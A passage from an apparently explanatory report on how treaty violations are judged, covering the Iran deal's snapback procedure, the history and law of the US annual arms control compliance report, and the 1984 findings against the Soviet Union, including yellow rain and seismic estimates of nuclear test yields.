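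The inspectors had better evidence than President Trump on whether Iran was complying. Even the European governments that later accused Iran dated the IAEA's reports of continuing non-performance from July 2019, more than a year after the United States had left the deal. The agency could contradict Trump but had no power to overrule him. His refusal to certify the deal had no effect under its terms and only gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a faster procedure. Congress did not do so, and Trump ended American participation in May 2018.

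Another part of the arrangement gave a participant's judgement much more force. The negotiators wanted sanctions to return quickly if Iran broke its commitments, and they did not want a permanent member of the Security Council to be able to veto their return. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) solved this by reversing the question on which the Council would vote. The procedure, called *snapback*, works as follows:

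1. A participating state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return automatically at the end of the 30 days, unless the Council decides otherwise or the complaining state reports that the issue has been resolved.

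A permanent member that wanted sanctions back could veto the resolution continuing the sanctions relief. No court or inspector had to confirm the complaint. The Council said only that it intended to consider the views of the states involved and of an advisory board. But a complaint had legal force only because the Council had already used its binding powers to decide what would follow from one. The resolution that set up this procedure also provided that the deal should not set a precedent for international law.

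Only participants in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could file a complaint to trigger snapback, the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The United States tried to do so in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, arguing that Security Council Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt, and most governments did not treat the sanctions as restored.

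Britain, France and Germany, known together as the E3, were still participants when they used the procedure on 28 August 2025. *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025) transmitted the notification from their foreign ministers. The ministers based their case on IAEA reports, whereas Trump had departed from the inspectors' assessment in 2017. In May 2025 the agency had reported more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium gas, when the deal's limit was 300 kg. About 409 kg of it was enriched to as much as 60 per cent, when the deal allowed no more than 3.67 per cent.

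On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the sanctions relief, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). The resolution needed nine votes in favour and nine members voted against it, so it would have failed even without a veto. A later attempt also failed, and the sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September (the evening of 27 September in New York).

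Iran, Russia and China rejected this. In a letter to the European Union's foreign policy chief, Iran argued that the E3 had no standing to use the procedure because they had failed to keep the deal themselves. Russia set out its objections in *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025). Russian diplomats later added that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the subject, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The E3 replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) that they had followed the resolution exactly and that snapback had cancelled the expiry date.

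The resolution cancels that date if the sanctions have already returned, so the dispute depends on whether the August notification was valid. The text favours the E3 on this point. It requires a notification from a participating state that believes there has been significant non-performance. That state need not have kept its own commitments, and participants are only encouraged to use the deal's own dispute procedure first. Iran has to persuade others that a more general principle, that a party should not profit from its own wrongdoing, overrides a procedure the Council spelled out in detail.

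Winning the textual argument did not get the sanctions enforced. The resolution had removed the veto only from the decision to bring the sanctions back, and the Council still needed agreement to run them. It could not agree on members for the panel of experts meant to report violations. By September 2026 the committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair, and Russia's ambassador told the Council that Moscow would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate, although eleven members voted for it, Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, had expected this kind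 of resistance and argued in *Snapback* that Russian and Chinese defiance would give other countries permission to ignore the sanctions too.

The three designs differ most in what happens when the parties fail to agree. In an arms control commission the complaint goes no further, in the WTO a panel's ruling stands unless someone appeals, and under the Iran deal the sanctions came back. The negotiators of any later agreement, including one on AI, would also have to decide what happens in that case.

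### Is unilateral judgement lawless?

Under international law, a state that has not accepted any court's jurisdiction may judge for itself whether a treaty has been broken, and so may its accuser. Governments accused in another state's national finding often object that nobody should be the judge in their own case, but international law does not forbid this. If it did, a government could break a treaty, refuse to go to court, and continue to benefit from the other side's compliance.

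A state is free to judge whether a treaty has been broken, but its judgement may be wrong, and other states need not accept it. The accused state has the same freedom. Iran's Foreign Ministry maintains that Iran invoked the nuclear deal's dispute clause itself on 10 May 2018, two days after Trump announced the American withdrawal. It says that the Joint Commission met twice without ending the other side's non-performance, and that Iran then gave notice that it would gradually stop keeping its own commitments. Iran therefore presents the enrichment that the E3 complained about as a lawful response to an earlier violation, while the E3 regard the enrichment as the violation. Without a tribunal that both sides accept, no legal ruling can settle the dispute.

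The objection is much stronger where states have agreed to let someone else decide whether a treaty has been broken. If the United States retaliated against a WTO violation without going through the WTO, it would break Article 23 even if it were right about the violation. The International Law Commission treats such rules as exceptions that displace the ordinary right to take countermeasures.

The commission's warning that a state judges at its own risk is also less of a restraint than it sounds, because it depends on someone being able to rule that the state was wrong. No court could have held the United States responsible for a mistaken finding about a Soviet radar, or the Soviet Union for a mistaken complaint about Minuteman shelters. The real restraints were political. The other side could retaliate, and allies could stop believing the accusations. Those restraints worked between two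 countries of similar military strength. The commission acknowledged that countermeasures can be abused and that inequality between states makes the abuse worse. A small country has the same legal right as a large one to reject a false accusation, but it has far fewer ways to punish the accuser.

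## How Congress created the American compliance report and what the law requires

International law allows a government to publish its judgement of another state's compliance but does not require it to. In the United States, Congress requires it. Congress ordered a single report on the Soviet Union in 1983, and by the end of 1985 it required one every year.

### From one report to an annual duty

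President Reagan set up an interagency Arms Control Verification Committee around the end of 1982, chaired by his national security adviser. Many members of Congress were also worried about Soviet conduct and wanted the administration to put its conclusions on record. Congress ordered a report in the fiscal 1984 authorisation act for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a small agency separate from the State Department. The one-sentence order, quoted in the fact sheet at the Reagan Library, covered the Soviet Union's "compliance or noncompliance" with agreements it had joined. It did not mention any other country, including the United States, or require a second report.

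Reagan replied on 23 January 1984 with a classified report on what he called Soviet noncompliance, and the White House published a fact sheet. The administration found at least a probable or likely violation on each of the seven matters the report covered.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1985, Congress called for further reports from the administration and for the release of a study that Reagan already had. The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a bipartisan panel of outside advisers, had spent a year on the study, *A Quarter Century of Soviet Compliance Practices Under Arms Control Commitments: 1958–1983*. The panel looked for long-term patterns and examined Soviet policy statements and unilateral promises as well as treaties. On 10 October 1984 Reagan sent Congress an unclassified summary and gave the full study to the two intelligence committees. In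 his covering letter (Reagan Library, 1984), he pointed out that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the panel's methods or conclusions. The study was therefore advice to the president rather than a finding of the United States government.

The administration's own second report followed on 1 February 1985, in classified and unclassified versions. It updated the seven original findings and added several more, according to Reagan's message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1985). Reagan held back other issues that officials were still reviewing. The administration sent Congress a third report on 23 December 1985.

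By then Congress had passed two reporting laws, both since repealed, which are listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The first, of 16 August 1985, added a section 52 to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which required reports on adherence to and compliance with arms control agreements in general, including American adherence. The second, of 8 November 1985, required the president to report every year on Soviet compliance. Both requirements were in force for the next eight years.

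### What the senators and the White House wanted

On 1 February 1984, nine days after Reagan's first report, Senator James McClure, an Idaho Republican, explained why he thought governments had to be made to speak about treaty violations. His remarks and the papers he submitted with them are in the Congressional Record's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984). McClure quoted Winston Churchill, who told the House of Commons in 1934 that British ministers surely knew Germany was building an air force, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited, but had avoided saying so. A foreign secretary who accused a great power of breaking a treaty would have had to stand by the charge, so it was easier to stay silent. A legal duty to report makes silence harder, because officials must either make the accusation or sign a report that leaves it out.

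The Reagan administration had reported on seven matters, but McClure counted more than 40 Soviet violations. He included questions that the two governments had settled in the Standing Consultative Commission, such as the unfamiliar silos whose purpose the United States had accepted in 1977. He also counted the breaking of a promise by the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev not to build mobile missiles. McClure wanted more than publicity. He complained that the United States had kept observing naval treaties in the 1930s after Japan had openly renounced them, and that some Americans now wanted to respond to Soviet violations in the same way.

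Reagan set out the White House's own plans for the reports in a secret directive of February 1987, *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Officials were to use briefings on the latest report to inform the public, Congress and allies about Soviet violations, and to keep pressing Moscow to correct them. They were also to build support for American responses and draw attention to the need for better verification in future treaties. American negotiators in Geneva would also receive the report.

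According to the directive, the unclassified version of the report contained only issues that American officials had already raised with the Soviet Union, while the classified version covered everything the verification committee had analysed. Soviet officials therefore had a chance to answer an accusation before the Americans made it public, although by Reagan's account their answers had not been good enough.

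The findings also helped Reagan justify his announcement on 27 May 1986 that the United States would stop observing the SALT I Interim Agreement and SALT II. He gave the continuing pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason in his directive. McClure had wanted this kind of consequence two years earlier, when Reagan was still promising that the United States would keep its own commitments.

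Supporters of arms control could instead use an official report to answer exaggerated accusations with evidence, as the Carter administration's papers had tried to do. The February 1985 report did so on one point. McClure had accused the Soviet Union of bringing missile equipment back to bases it was supposed to have closed, but the administration found that Moscow was currently complying with the SALT I rules on reusing such sites. By December, however, the administration was listing the SALT I Interim Agreement among those the Soviet Union had violated.

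### From Soviet conduct to many countries

The reports that Reagan sent Congress under the title of Soviet noncompliance dealt only with that subject, but the parallel reports under section 52 were broader from the start. The first section 52 report, in January 1986, covered American conduct and other countries' compliance with both bilateral and multilateral agreements. The administration put its information on violations of multilateral agreements in a classified attachment, however, so the public saw little of the wider coverage. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, reviewed the whole series in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020). His statement that the early editions focused exclusively on Soviet noncompliance is true of Reagan's reports under that title but not of the section 52 reports.

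The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main subject of the reports, and American officials turned to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In the 1993 report they called this a major concern and complained that a number of countries were disregarding their commitments. In December 1993 Congress repealed the separate report on Soviet compliance. In April 1994 it replaced section 52 with a new provision covering all countries. That provision has been amended several times and is still in force as section 2593a of title 22 of the U.S. Code.

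| Year | What Congress changed |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Created the present report and added a discussion of broken commitments on nuclear proliferation |
| 1998 | Transferred authorship from ACDA to the State Department from April 1999 and required the intelligence chief's concurrence |
| 1999 | Added political commitments, including the Missile Technology Control Regime, and a duty to identify every open question |
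| 2002 | Moved the deadline from 31 January to 15 April |
| 2013 | Sent the report to six committees, where previously only the Speaker of the House and one Senate chairman had received it, and required a yearly briefing |
| 2015 | Dropped the briefing and required the Director of National Intelligence to report if the president is late |

After 1994 the reports began to assess other nations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. According to Ford, the State Department added the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which countries promise to restrict missile exports, in 2003. By 2025 the report had chapters on Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, whose conduct raised questions about their compliance with the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments on military openness in Europe.

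The law still limits the report to agreements and commitments in which the United States takes part. For example, the report does not cover violations of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because the United States has never joined it.

Under the 1994 law, the director of ACDA wrote the report and only had to *consult* the secretary of state and the intelligence chief, which meant seeking their views. When ACDA became part of the State Department in 1999, the secretary of state took over as author, and the intelligence chief gained the right of *concurrence*, which means that the intelligence chief has to agree to the report. The secretary of state still only has to consult the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

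It made sense to give someone outside the State Department more power, because the department conducts diplomacy with the countries it judges and may have reasons to delay or soften an accusation. The intelligence chief can refuse to endorse an account that misstates the evidence, but does not decide the legal question of what a treaty prohibits.

Responsibility for the report has moved between several State Department bureaus. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation issued the 2010 edition, according to the U.S. Department of State. The Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability led the work in April 2025. Three months later, the department merged that bureau with the one responsible for nonproliferation. Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno told senators that the two had often been at odds (DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions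 at the State Department*).

### The present law, clause by clause

Subsection (a) of section 2593a sets the deadline and names the participants. By 15 April each year the president must send the congressional committees a report that the secretary of state has prepared. The text still requires the concurrence of the "Director of Central Intelligence", but under a later law this now means the Director of National Intelligence. The report must contain six things:

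1. The government's objectives for arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament in the coming year.
2. The status of current negotiations and their prospects.
3. An assessment of how well the United States has kept its own obligations.
4. An assessment of how well other nations have kept theirs.
5. A discussion of any serious failure by a foreign government to keep its binding commitments to the United States on nuclear proliferation, including the combined military significance of all such violations.
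6. A list of "each and every question" about other countries' compliance with their agreements with the United States, unclassified as far as practicable.

The fourth item connects the public report with the joint commissions and other private channels. When there is a compliance question, the secretary of state must describe each significant issue that the United States has raised with the other government, along with past and planned efforts to resolve it. The law does not require those efforts to succeed or even to take place in a commission. On Burma in 2025, the U.S. Department of State could report little more than that the United States had called on the country to accept stronger nuclear inspections and had planned internally for work with a future civilian government.

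The secretary must also assess any damage to American security and recommend steps to repair it. If the president reports two years in a row that a country is not fully complying with its binding nonproliferation commitments to the United States, subsection (c) requires the second report to assess what actions would compensate for the violations.

Subsection (b) requires an unclassified report but allows classified annexes. The report must summarise in detail, "at least in classified annexes", what the intelligence agencies know and have concluded about possible noncompliance. Members of the committees can then compare the department's finding with the agencies' own analysis. Other readers see only the finding and whatever evidence the government has decided it can release.

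Under subsection (d), once a significant issue has appeared in any report since 1995, later reports must discuss it until it is resolved and the committees have received the details. This probably explains why Burma still had an entry in 2025, although the department had no new concerns or analysis to report and referred readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions.

An annual report can miss a violation that officials discover in May, and in 2014 Congress added a procedure for such cases. OpenJurist's *Annual report to Congress* reproduces it alongside the main statute. It applies when the secretary of defense has substantial reason to believe that foreign activity may be inconsistent with an arms control treaty and seriously threatens national security, and the latest report omits the case or describes a significantly different one. The steps are as follows:

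1. The secretary of defense, after consulting the secretary of state and the Director of National Intelligence, notifies the president.
2. The president refers the case to the secretary of state, who arranges a review by the agencies concerned.
3. Within 60 days of the referral, the secretary of state sends the results to Congress.

This lets the Defense Department start an inquiry that the State Department might prefer to postpone. The State Department still conducts the review and can conclude that no violation occurred.

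### Late reports and the 2026 edition

The statute sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and administrations have often been late. The 2010 edition came out in July, the 2012 edition is dated August and the 2014 edition July. *Annual Compliance Report* (Spring and Dodge, 2012), by two Heritage Foundation analysts, also criticised the 2012 edition's content, calling it "an exercise in ambiguity". OpenJurist lists only one court decision that has applied the section, in a case that the Marshall Islands brought against the United States.

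Congress responded in 2013 by requiring the president to brief the committees on the latest report by 15 May each year. In 2015 it replaced the briefing requirement with a stronger rule. If the president misses the 15 April deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send the committees an unclassified assessment of other nations' adherence by 15 June, with a classified annex if necessary.

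In the substitute report, the Director of National Intelligence would have to identify countries that had acted inconsistently with their obligations, but would not have to assess American conduct or describe diplomatic efforts to resolve each case. The State Department would also lose control of the text, which should encourage it to finish its own report on time. However, the substitute report would put the intelligence agencies in the unusual position of publicly judging treaty compliance.

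According to Ford, the State Department sent Congress an unclassified executive summary on 15 April 2020, but The Washington Times (2020) reported that the full unclassified report did not become public until 23 June. The statute does not specify whether a summary is enough to meet the April deadline. If it isn't, the Director of National Intelligence should have reported by 15 June.

The latest edition found is from April 2025. As of early December 2026, no public record of a 2026 edition has been found, so it is unclear whether the president submitted one or in what form. Congress may have received a report that was never published, because section 2593a requires the president to submit an unclassified report to the committees but does not require anyone to publish it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* quotes a "2026 Department of State report" on Russian warheads,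 which could be the compliance report or a different document. If the president missed the deadline, the duty to report passed to the Director of National Intelligence.

### Soviet counter-charges

Congress's 1983 order covered only Soviet behaviour. Moscow answered Reagan's report within a week with a note entitled "The United States Is Violating Its International Commitments", which the State Department received on 28 January 1984. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* published it two days later. The State Department dismissed the note as "a familiar list of spurious counter-charges". McClure counted at least 20 charges in it and listed them in the Congressional Record, with the department's replies and his own comments.

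Many of the charges were familiar from the Standing Consultative Commission, where Soviet delegates had already complained about the shelters over Minuteman silos, the radar on Shemya Island, new American early-warning radars and leaks to the press. Others concerned American policy more than any specific treaty obligation, such as the charges that Washington was seeking military superiority and had abandoned talks on nuclear testing and anti-satellite weapons. But several of the charges resembled accusations that the United States was making, or would soon make, against the Soviet Union.

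| Subject | Soviet charge | American reply | American charge against the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| New missiles | The United States planned two new types, the MX and the Midgetman | SALT II limited flight tests and deployment, and the Midgetman was still on the drawing board | Testing a second new type, the SS-X-25 |
| Large radars | New Pave Paws radars could support a nationwide missile defence | The radars were on the edge of American territory and faced outwards, as the ABM Treaty allowed | Building an inland radar near Krasnoyarsk |
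| Concealment | Shelters had hidden work to convert Minuteman silos for missiles with several warheads | The shelters kept out the weather, and no such conversion took place | Encrypting signals from missile tests |
| Size of nuclear tests | Some American tests had exceeded the agreed limit | No American test had exceeded 150 kilotons since the limit took effect | Probably exceeding the same limit |
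| Radioactive leaks | Debris from underground tests had left American territory | There had been a few leaks, but only one minor, local one in the past decade | Allowing debris to leave Soviet territory, a charge added in 1985 |

The treaty texts supported the American replies on missiles and radars. SALT II did not prohibit either side from designing a missile, and the American radars differed in an important way from the one near Krasnoyarsk because of their location. A Soviet complaint about Reagan's plans for missile defences in space was similarly weak because the ABM Treaty allowed research. Today's American reports would not include a finding on such plans either.

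The American replies on nuclear tests were less convincing to anyone without access to secret data. The Soviet note referred to "data in the possession of the Soviet side" but did not disclose them. The State Department simply denied the charge, and McClure added, "This is a true statement." The department admitted several radioactive leaks. The 1963 treaty at issue prohibited explosions that spread debris beyond a country's borders, but the department did not say directly whether any of the earlier leaks had done so.

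### How the United States judges itself

Section 52 gave the administration a regular place to answer such complaints. The director of ACDA prepared the first report under it in coordination with the same departments and intelligence officials who helped judge the Soviet Union. In the accompanying letter, Reagan (1986) told Congress that the United States had kept its treaty obligations and political promises and was still keeping them. He said the government applied rigid standards and procedures to its own programmes.

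In the next year's letter, Reagan (1987) again declared the United States compliant, but now with all "current" obligations and commitments. Since the previous letter, he had abandoned the SALT limits, and in November 1986 the United States had deployed a 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles, which it had said would end its technical observance of SALT II. He told Congress that the new report would no longer discuss Soviet allegations about the two SALT agreements, which implies that the 1986 report had.

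Reagan's claim was narrowly accurate, because neither SALT agreement was in force and he had publicly announced that he was giving up the political commitment to observe them. But this change in policy did not make Soviet complaints about past American conduct less valid. Reagan had decided both which commitments the self-assessment would cover and whether his government had kept them.

The present statute leaves less room for this. Besides assessing American adherence, the report must describe each agency's procedures for ensuring it and any military programmes that bear directly on it. The report must also list "any substantive questions raised during the preceding year and any corrective action taken". Compliance review groups in the Defense Department check the department's own activities, and officials from several agencies review formal complaints from other countries.

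In the self-assessment in Part I of the 2025 report, the U.S. Department of State wrote that when other countries had formally raised a "legitimate" concern, the United States had reviewed the matter to confirm that it was in compliance. The department did not name the countries or describe their complaints there, although it may have done so in the classified annexes. Readers of the public text cannot tell which complaints it considered legitimate, or why.

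Some of the claims in Part I are easier to check. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, and a third party, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, verified the destruction. The United States also says it has conducted no nuclear explosive tests since 1992, and other countries can monitor for such tests with seismic sensors. In 2025, the second Trump administration was judging conduct under President Biden, which gave it some political distance. But the same agencies supplied most of the expertise, and no foreign government had to agree.

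The assessment of New START was harder for outsiders to accept on trust. The department concluded that American conduct in 2024 was consistent with the treaty because it considered withholding information, including missile-test telemetry, a lawful countermeasure. That conclusion depended on the department's own finding against Russia, and if that finding was wrong, the United States was violating the treaty by withholding the information.

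## Degrees of certainty, tested on the seven findings of 1984

Russian admissions and better science have since made it possible to check several of the graded accusations the Reagan administration made against the Soviet Union in 1984.

### What the grades implied

The administration used four grades of certainty. It accused the Soviet Union without qualification of violations involving chemical, biological and toxin weapons, the Zapad-81 military exercise, and the encryption of missile-test signals. It judged that the radar near Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" broke the ABM Treaty. It called two intercontinental missiles, the SS-X-25 and the SS-16, "probable" violations of SALT II, and several underground nuclear tests a "likely" violation of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

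The fact sheet at the Reagan Library does not define these words, and in ordinary English "probable" and "likely" mean much the same. But the caveats suggest an order, with "likely" probably the weakest of the four. Officials called the evidence on both missiles "somewhat ambiguous", and on the SS-16 they also admitted that they could not reach a definitive conclusion. They made the same admission about the nuclear tests, where they called the evidence "ambiguous" without the "somewhat" and also cited uncertainties in verification.

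In rough legal terms, a plain "violation" implies something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, while "probable" implies the usual civil standard, that a claim is more likely true than false. But officials never committed themselves to either standard, and one described a much lower one. In June 1988 a House committee asked William Burns, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to explain the finding on nuclear tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) quotes his answer. He said that the aim was to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying, and that the United States could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets are violating the treaty, he explained. On this reasoning, the accused state has to prove its innocence, and the accuser's poor instruments count against the accused.

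Officials added more phrases for degrees of certainty as they examined more issues. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) reported a "potential violation" over movable missile-defence components and an "ambiguous situation" over launchers that might reload quickly. His officials wrote that they had too little evidence to fully assess the simultaneous operation of air defence and missile defence equipment. In the same finding, they concluded that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, and that in several cases a violation might be "highly probable".

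More recent wording often stops short of alleging a violation. Christopher Ford's review of the series contains several examples. In 2020 the State Department wrote that it "cannot certify" that Russia had fully declared its chemical weapons. This puts the burden of proof on Russia, with some justification, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make complete declarations. After Russia suspended an agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium in 2016, the department said that the suspension was not itself a violation but "raises concerns" about Russia's future conduct, a phrase that officials can use whenever they have a reason to worry.

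When the wording changes between reports, readers may not know whether the facts or the standard changed. In 2005 the department judged that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons programme. By 2010 it saw no sign that Russian research had a prohibited purpose, but said it was unclear whether Russia had met its obligations over what it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia might have closed the programme, or American officials might have become less willing to infer from the same evidence that one existed.

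### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the treaty

Each grade also combined doubt about what the other side did with doubt about whether the treaty prohibited it. A government may know the facts and still have the second doubt. Better satellites and more seismic stations can reduce doubt about the facts, but only the parties can clarify an unclear treaty.

SALT II clearly banned producing, testing or deploying the SS-16 missile, but American officials were unsure what was happening at Plesetsk, a missile site in northern Russia. The Soviet Union was clearly encrypting its test signals, but the treaty did not specify how much encryption impeded verification. The administration still called the encryption a plain violation, which suggests that its grades reflected confidence in the facts more than confidence in the law.

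Everyone knew where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced. The ABM Treaty limited where early-warning radars could stand, but those limits did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space, so whether the radar broke the treaty depended on its purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a critique from a group that supported arms control, found the Soviet claim that it would track satellites fairly credible. Because the radar was badly placed to give early warning of missiles, the federation thought it would guide attacks on satellites. The federation was wrong, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later admitted that the radar was a clear violation.

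The SS-X-25 raised both kinds of doubt. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already declared the SS-X-24 as its new type. According to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, Moscow described the SS-X-25 as a modernisation of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing type by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of its payload), or if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant. American analysts saw too many improvements to call the missile a modernisation, but some thought the treaty's definition was loose enough to allow it.

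The administration had a second argument in case the SS-X-25 was judged to be an existing type. On an existing type of missile with a single warhead, the reentry vehicle that carries the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. This rule stopped a country from testing a missile with one light warhead and later adding more. In the one test for which the Americans had data, the SS-X-25's reentry vehicle made up less than half. The administration could therefore claim a violation of either the limit on new types or the weight rule, however the missile was classified. This made its case strong, although the claim about weight relied on a single test.

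Reagan's covering message was less careful. He told Congress that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the limit on new types of missile and *was* violating a weight rule for modernised missiles. The same missile could not break both rules, because the weight rule applied only to existing types. The fact sheet had presented the two charges as alternatives, but Reagan reported both as violations and expressed more certainty about the fallback charge.

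Small changes in wording also altered the charge about Zapad-81. The Soviet Union announced the exercise but, according to Reagan's 1987 report, left out its name and the number of troops. Ford overstated the breach in 2020 when he wrote that Moscow had failed to give notification of the exercise.

The table compares all seven issues. For some, the only record of the Soviet answer is the administration's general statement that it had raised every issue and received no satisfaction.

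| Issue | Obligation | Evidence in 1984 | Wording | Soviet answer | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and toxin weapons | No biological or toxin weapons; no first use of chemical or biological weapons in war | Suspect Soviet facilities; accounts and samples from Laos, Kampuchea and Afghanistan | Violation | Denied the charges | Russia admitted the biological programme; scientists disputed the toxin attacks |
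| Zapad-81 exercise | Advance notice, with details, of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 ground troops | Notice lacked the exercise's name and troop numbers | Violation of a political commitment | Did not satisfy Washington | By 1987 Washington agreed that Moscow had since announced every exercise of this size |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outwards | Inland site, orientation and capability | "Almost certainly" a violation | The radar was for tracking satellites | Soviet foreign minister admitted a violation |
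| Telemetry encryption | No encryption that impedes verification | Heavy encryption in tests of new missiles | Violation | Offered ways to settle the issue | Washington repeated the charge in 1987 |
| SS-X-25 missile | One new type; weight rule for existing types | Apparent differences from the SS-13; weight data from one test | "Probable" violation | The missile was a modernised SS-13 | Washington called it a plain violation by 1987 |
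| SS-16 missile | No production, testing or deployment | Activity at Plesetsk | "Probable" violation | Did not satisfy Washington | Washington still said "probably" in 1987 |
| Nuclear test yields | No weapon test above 150 kilotons | Seismic magnitudes | "Likely" violation | Rejected the charge | Corrected estimates fit the limit |

### Biological weapons and yellow rain

The first finding accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological warfare programme at home and of helping to produce, transfer and use toxins and other lethal chemicals in Laos, Kampuchea (now Cambodia) and Afghanistan. The administration concluded from both accusations that Moscow had "repeatedly violated" its legal obligations.

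The accusation about the domestic programme was correct. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits developing, producing or keeping such weapons, and it denied having any. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin's government acknowledged that the Soviet programme had existed. Later American reports, in a passage that Ford reproduces, recorded Russia's acceptance that it "inherited past Soviet offensive programs of biological research and development". An admission by the accused state's successor is about the best confirmation a finding can get. But it did not settle what happened to the programme afterwards, and the State Department complained for years that Russia's annual declarations since 1992 failed to show whether it had destroyed the programme or converted it to peaceful use.

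The accusation about toxin attacks fared much worse. From the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos said that aircraft had released a yellow substance and that people then vomited, bled and sometimes died. In September 1981 the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence. A laboratory had found trichothecene mycotoxins, poisons that some moulds produce, on a leaf and stem from Kampuchea. American officials later cited toxins in other samples, including blood and urine from people who said they had been attacked.

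Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard University, doubted that the yellow substance was a weapon. The spots witnesses had collected were mostly pollen. Government scientists suggested that the attackers had added pollen to help carry the toxin, but Meselson and his colleagues found that the grains had lost their protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it. Asian honeybees leave their nests together to defecate in flight and can scatter yellow spots over a wide area without anyone on the ground noticing the swarm. Meselson's team experienced such a shower in Thailand in 1984.

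The laboratory evidence was also weak. Most of the positive results came from very few laboratories, while American army and British government scientists tested dozens of samples without finding the toxins. The moulds that make trichothecenes can grow on food. Bee droppings do not explain every illness or death the refugees described, and some analysts still believe that attacks of some kind took place. But the yellow spots had been the refugees' most tangible evidence, and Meselson gave a convincing natural explanation for them.

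He also produced evidence against Moscow. In 1994 he and other scientists published a study tracing a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk to a military facility there, as the American government had long maintained.

The administration never withdrew the charge. In 1987 Reagan reported no confirmed lethal attacks since the beginning of 1984. His officials added that several studies of continuing reports had produced no positive results "according to our strict standards of evidence", but saw no reason to change their judgement about earlier years. They did not address the main question of whether the earlier samples would have met the same standards. The confirmations might have stopped because publicity led the Soviet Union and its allies to end the attacks, or because more careful testing no longer produced false alarms.

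### How geology made Soviet nuclear tests look too large

The dispute over nuclear tests was about measuring their *yield*, the energy they released. A 150-kiloton limit applied from 31 March 1976, although the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect a test of that size, but working out its yield was difficult.

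Seismologists begin by measuring the waves from an explosion and calculating a magnitude. They use mainly P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior and usually arrive first. The magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield:

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

Here *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and *b* is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. To estimate an unknown yield, an analyst turns the equation round:

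Y = 10^((m − a) / b)

The analyst needs explosions of known yield to find *a* and *b*. The United States had data from such explosions at its own site in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara, but not from the main Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, explains why the Nevada constants could not be used unchanged in Kazakhstan. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits the waves strongly, so the same explosion produces a larger magnitude there than in Nevada.

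The agency gives the general form of the American equation, including a correction for this difference, but the government kept the constants secret. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) lists values that other seismologists had published. For Nevada, *a* is 3.92 and *b* is 0.81, and for Semipalatinsk, *a* is 4.45 and *b* is 0.75.

Suppose that a Soviet test produces a magnitude of 6.08. The two calibrations give very different yields:

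- **Nevada:** (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.667, and 10^2.667 is about 464 kilotons.
- **Semipalatinsk:** (6.08 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.173, and 10^2.173 is about 149 kilotons.

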